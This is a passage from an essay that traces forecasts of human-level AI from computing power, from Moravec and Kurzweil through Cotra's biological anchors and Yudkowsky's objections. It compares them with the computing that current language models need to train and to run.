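Moravec supports this weaker claim with the history of AI programs. For three decades they ran at about 1 MIPS, while computers in general became about a hundred thousand times as powerful. After 1990 the computing power available to a single AI program doubled every year, and Moravec saw abilities improve with it. Programs for reading printed text that ran at 10 MIPS had relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while those running at 100 MIPS could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

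He found the same pattern in robot vision, his own field:

| MIPS | What a vision program can do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 | Follow complicated grey patches, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find objects in clutter |

Chess is a useful comparison because computer companies kept lending chess programmers their best machines. Chess programs improved steadily, from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Moravec credits a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the machines could explore. Other AI researchers worked over the same period with much the same programming ideas, but without such powerful hardware.

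Hanson thought Moravec had picked a biased sample. Progress in chess, image analysis and speech recognition had kept up with computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they saw that speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson asked whether faster computers would also speed up the gathering of those terabytes, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI".

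Language models have since provided a better answer than Moravec's. They acquire knowledge by processing huge amounts of text, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites research showing that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size. Laboratories can now use computing power to give models much of the knowledge that Hanson's researchers expected to encode by hand.

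McCarthy raised a different objection in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. He also argued that Moravec should have been able to demonstrate his brute-force solution to vision without waiting for faster computers, since by Moravec's own estimates a new PDP-10 model could fully process a large picture in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

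The test is fair for a finished program, but researchers have to run a program many times before it works. Moravec's colleagues found objects in clutter at 10 MIPS, but each run took about an hour. He said he had no data on harder tasks because research careers are too short. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase in computing power that Moravec wanted.

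### Where the software would come from

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil thought hardware would be enough by itself. Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. He predicted human-level AI by 2029, six years after he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second. Moravec expected software to come from trial and error, mostly in a commercial robot industry. He thought this was feasible because evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including all the failures, and engineers had already retraced much of that path.

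The basic objection is that the right software may be very hard to create. Carlsmith cites the computer scientists Jaron Lanier and Stuart Russell, among others, for this view. A graph of computer prices can't show when that will happen. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on Moravec's paper in 1998, unintentionally illustrated the problem. He guessed that $6,000 of reprogrammable chips would give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue on other tasks too. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming.

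Machine learning changed this argument because training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. More computing power can therefore solve part of the software problem. If Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 proves about right, training will be the main reason.

### Training against running

Training a machine learning program typically takes far more computing than running it once, because the program has to run many times in order to learn. In Carlsmith's example, the image network took a billion times as much computing to train as to classify one picture. AlphaGo Zero, the AI company DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself during training.

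In 1998 Moravec wrote that robot makers would train their programs on large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer in a robot, and then copy the results into every robot. He is often said to have overlooked the computing power needed for training, but this passage shows that he considered it. For a robot at his threshold of 10^14 operations per second, the factory computer would run at 10^17 and perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. He was right that programs would be trained centrally and then copied, but his thousandfold allowance looks small today.

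Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her 2020 forecast on the computation needed for training. She estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain and how many examples it would need to learn from, and multiplied the two to get the total. She then estimated when some project could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms. She did this for several targets, from the computation a brain does in one lifetime to that done by all animal brains during evolution, and weighted the results by how plausible she found each target.

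*Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Ajeya Cotra's forecast for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world profoundly: a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. According to the essay, she expected that training a program that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s would take about 10^33 operations. A computer just fast enough to run the program would need about three billion years to train it. Her forecast therefore depends on how much the richest project can spend, and hardly at all on the price of a home computer.

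### The dispute over biological anchors

Yudkowsky objected to all estimates of AI's needs from biology, including forecasts he had made himself when young. He argued that the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He compared such estimates to predicting AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, the power the brain uses. Nobody would make that prediction, because computers and brains use energy so differently, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect them to use computation more similarly.

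He was confident, though, that a well-designed program could match a person with less computing than the brain uses. Neurons are slow, so recognising something at a glance must take no more than about 100 steps in a row. A fast computer can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't always speed up a calculation whose steps depend on each other. The brain may therefore use a huge number of parallel operations on problems that a computer could solve with a few sequential ones. It is also easier to imitate noisy synapses with precise arithmetic than to do precise arithmetic with noisy synapses.

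This is a good reason to think a brain-based threshold may be far too high. But it doesn't provide a lower number, and the advantage of sequential steps applies less to neural networks, which mostly do arithmetic in parallel.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's figures are better read as a soft upper limit than as a prediction of how anyone will build AGI. He reasoned that once some project can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have built AGI that way or found a cheaper way. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level machines between 2010 and 2020, which he found impressive compared with the view of most people at the time that such machines were nowhere close.

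An upper limit holds only if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky suspected that it didn't, and guessed that OpenAI's GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level of a future GPT-4. Models descended from that design have since gone far beyond GPT-4, so the evidence on this point favours Karnofsky and Cotra.

Yudkowsky did better on the date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a later Astral Codex Ten essay, compares Cotra's assumptions with what has happened since. She expected the effective computing behind the best models, which combines more computation with better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her largest error was about algorithms. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, and assumed slower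 progress for transformative AI. Algorithms for the best models improved much faster, tripling the effective computing from a given amount of computation every year.

GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, so Cotra's figure of 10^33 was ten billion times more. If effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, it increases that much in 9.7 years, which gives 2030. John Crox got the same date in 2025 when he put measured growth rates into an updated version of Cotra's model. At 3.6-fold a year, the increase would take 18 years, which gives 2038. This is still well before her date of 2052, so the rest of the difference must come from other parts of her model.

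The 10.7-fold annual gain is the product of 3.6-fold more computation and 3.0-fold better algorithms, so computation accounts for about 54 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. But most of the extra computation came from bigger budgets and longer training runs. Cheaper computing, which Epoch AI measured at 49 percent a year for AI chips, accounts for only about a sixth of the total gain. Moravec and Kurzweil plotted this smaller part, the growth in computation that a fixed budget can buy. Hardware also contributes indirectly, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

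### What a language model costs to run

Running a trained model takes far less computing. By the count in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), each active weight, or parameter, takes two operations per token, so the running cost is roughly

FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

A model with 30 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second needs 2 × 3 × 10^10 × 50 = 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Attention adds little computation in a short conversation, but the amount grows with the length of the text.

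Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta with about 30 billion parameters, is close to this example. According to Digital Trends' *Meta's new AI model runs entirely offline*, it generates 74.9 tokens a second on an RTX 5090, or 233.4 with an accelerator that guesses several tokens ahead. The faster speed requires at least 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s if all the weights are active, because the main model still has to check every guess. Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) gives its speed as about 200 tokens a second on two RTX 3090s.

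Companies don't publish the sizes of their best closed models. The last row of the table assumes a trillion active parameters, which is within the range of outside guesses.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of 10^14 | Share of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 3 billion | 200 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 75 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 4.5% | 0.45% |
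| Muse Glimmer, accelerated | 30 billion | 233 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 14% | 1.4% |
| Frontier model, assumed size | 1 trillion | 50 | 10^14 | 100% | 10% |

Data centre speeds provide a check that includes attention and wasted capacity. Epoch AI estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, rated at 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s in FP4, can generate about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6. This trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was the most capable open model when Epoch wrote in May 2026. That is 1.8 × 10^12 rated operations per token, so a user receiving 50 tokens a second uses about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s of the rack's rated capacity. This is just under Moravec's threshold, and it includes the computation for reading eight input tokens for each token generated.

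Speed per user understates how much computing a busy person can use, because one person may run several programs at once. Epoch AI calculated that Meta's employees average about a million output tokens a day, assuming 25 input tokens per output token. Running that workload on Kimi K2.6 would use roughly 6 × 10^18 rated operations per employee per day. A brain running at a petaflop would do about five times as many in an eight-hour day, and one running at 10^14 operations per second would do about half as many.

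### What the models can do on that budget

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power gradually floods. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, which flooded first, and chess and theorem proving are the foothills. The peaks are movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which evolution had a very long time to perfect. Moravec expected the flood to reach the peaks around the middle of this century.

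His picture fits today's models fairly well. The foothills are under water, and so is much office work. The research group METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. In early 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* described AI systems as about to reach tasks that take a full day, and the strongest models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person longer than that. Even Muse Glimmer, which runs on one graphics card, has a range that no person has. It supports over 100 languages and can keep track of a conversation more than 131,000 tokens long.

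Models this small also have obvious weaknesses. Inkling 2 Mini beat Qwen 3.8, a dense 27-billion-parameter model, on most published coding benchmarks, but in the first independent test of real coding work, it read the code and made no edits. Muse Glimmer is good at planning but worse than comparable models at operating a desktop computer. It answers only in text, and its knowledge stops in January 2026, whereas a person keeps learning on the job.

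Long documents can also be slow to process. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested Qwen 3.8 in the program llama.cpp with the longest text the model accepts, and the card took about 30 minutes to produce the first word. The testers blamed the software, since the card can do the arithmetic much faster than that.

Small models also store less knowledge, and faster arithmetic doesn't change that. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites research estimating that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 30 billion parameters can hold about 10^11 bits, a hundredth of the 10^13 that Kurzweil estimated for reproducing the brain's function. Memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters by one estimate.

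Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In an earlier comparison, it found that models running on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months before. Epoch warned that the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for benchmarks.

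The same card therefore does more each year as programs improve. The speed needed for a given ability keeps falling, which a fixed threshold such as 10^14 FLOP/s can't reflect. For reading, writing and programming, 10^14 FLOP/s now looks like enough, and a petaflop looks like more than enough. Some of the computation models use goes toward working faster than a human would need to. At a speaking pace of about four tokens a second, a model with 30 billion active parameters needs only 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

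Estimates of the brain's computing power cover all of its work, including seeing, moving and learning, and a language model does only some of that. The small amount of computing needed to run one is therefore weak evidence about robots. But it is strong evidence against the idea that a machine needs to copy the brain's 10^14 or more synapses to do skilled mental work, since Muse Glimmer has at most a three-thousandth as many weights.

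### A lifetime of computing

Today's models use far more computing in training than a person does. A brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds). Training GPT-3 took a tenth of that. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year for the largest training runs. If they have grown at that rate since GPT-3, they reached about 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026.

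| | Operations | Thirty-year brains at 10^15 | Time on one RTX 5090 at peak FP16 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10^23 | 0.1 | 8 years |
| One brain for 30 years | 10^24 | 1 | 76 years |
| Largest runs in 2026, extrapolated | 2 × 10^26 | 200 | 15,000 years |
| Cotra's estimate for a 10^16 FLOP/s program | 10^33 | 1 billion | 76 billion years |

At Moravec's threshold of 10^14, the 2026 runs used about 2,000 lifetimes of computing, and at Kurzweil's 10^16 they used about 20. By any of the three figures, frontier models need more computing to learn than a person does, although they also learn far more languages and subjects than anyone could in 30 years.

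A person doesn't start from nothing either, because evolution shaped the brain before birth. That is why Cotra included evolution's computing among her targets. Frontier models already do a lot of skilled work after about a five-millionth of the 10^33 operations in the table, and better algorithms explain only part of that difference. Since 2020 they have made each operation about 700 times as effective, so the 2026 runs are equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms.

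Even if a program could learn as efficiently as a person, a petaflop desktop would take 30 years to train it from scratch, though it could load an already trained copy in minutes.
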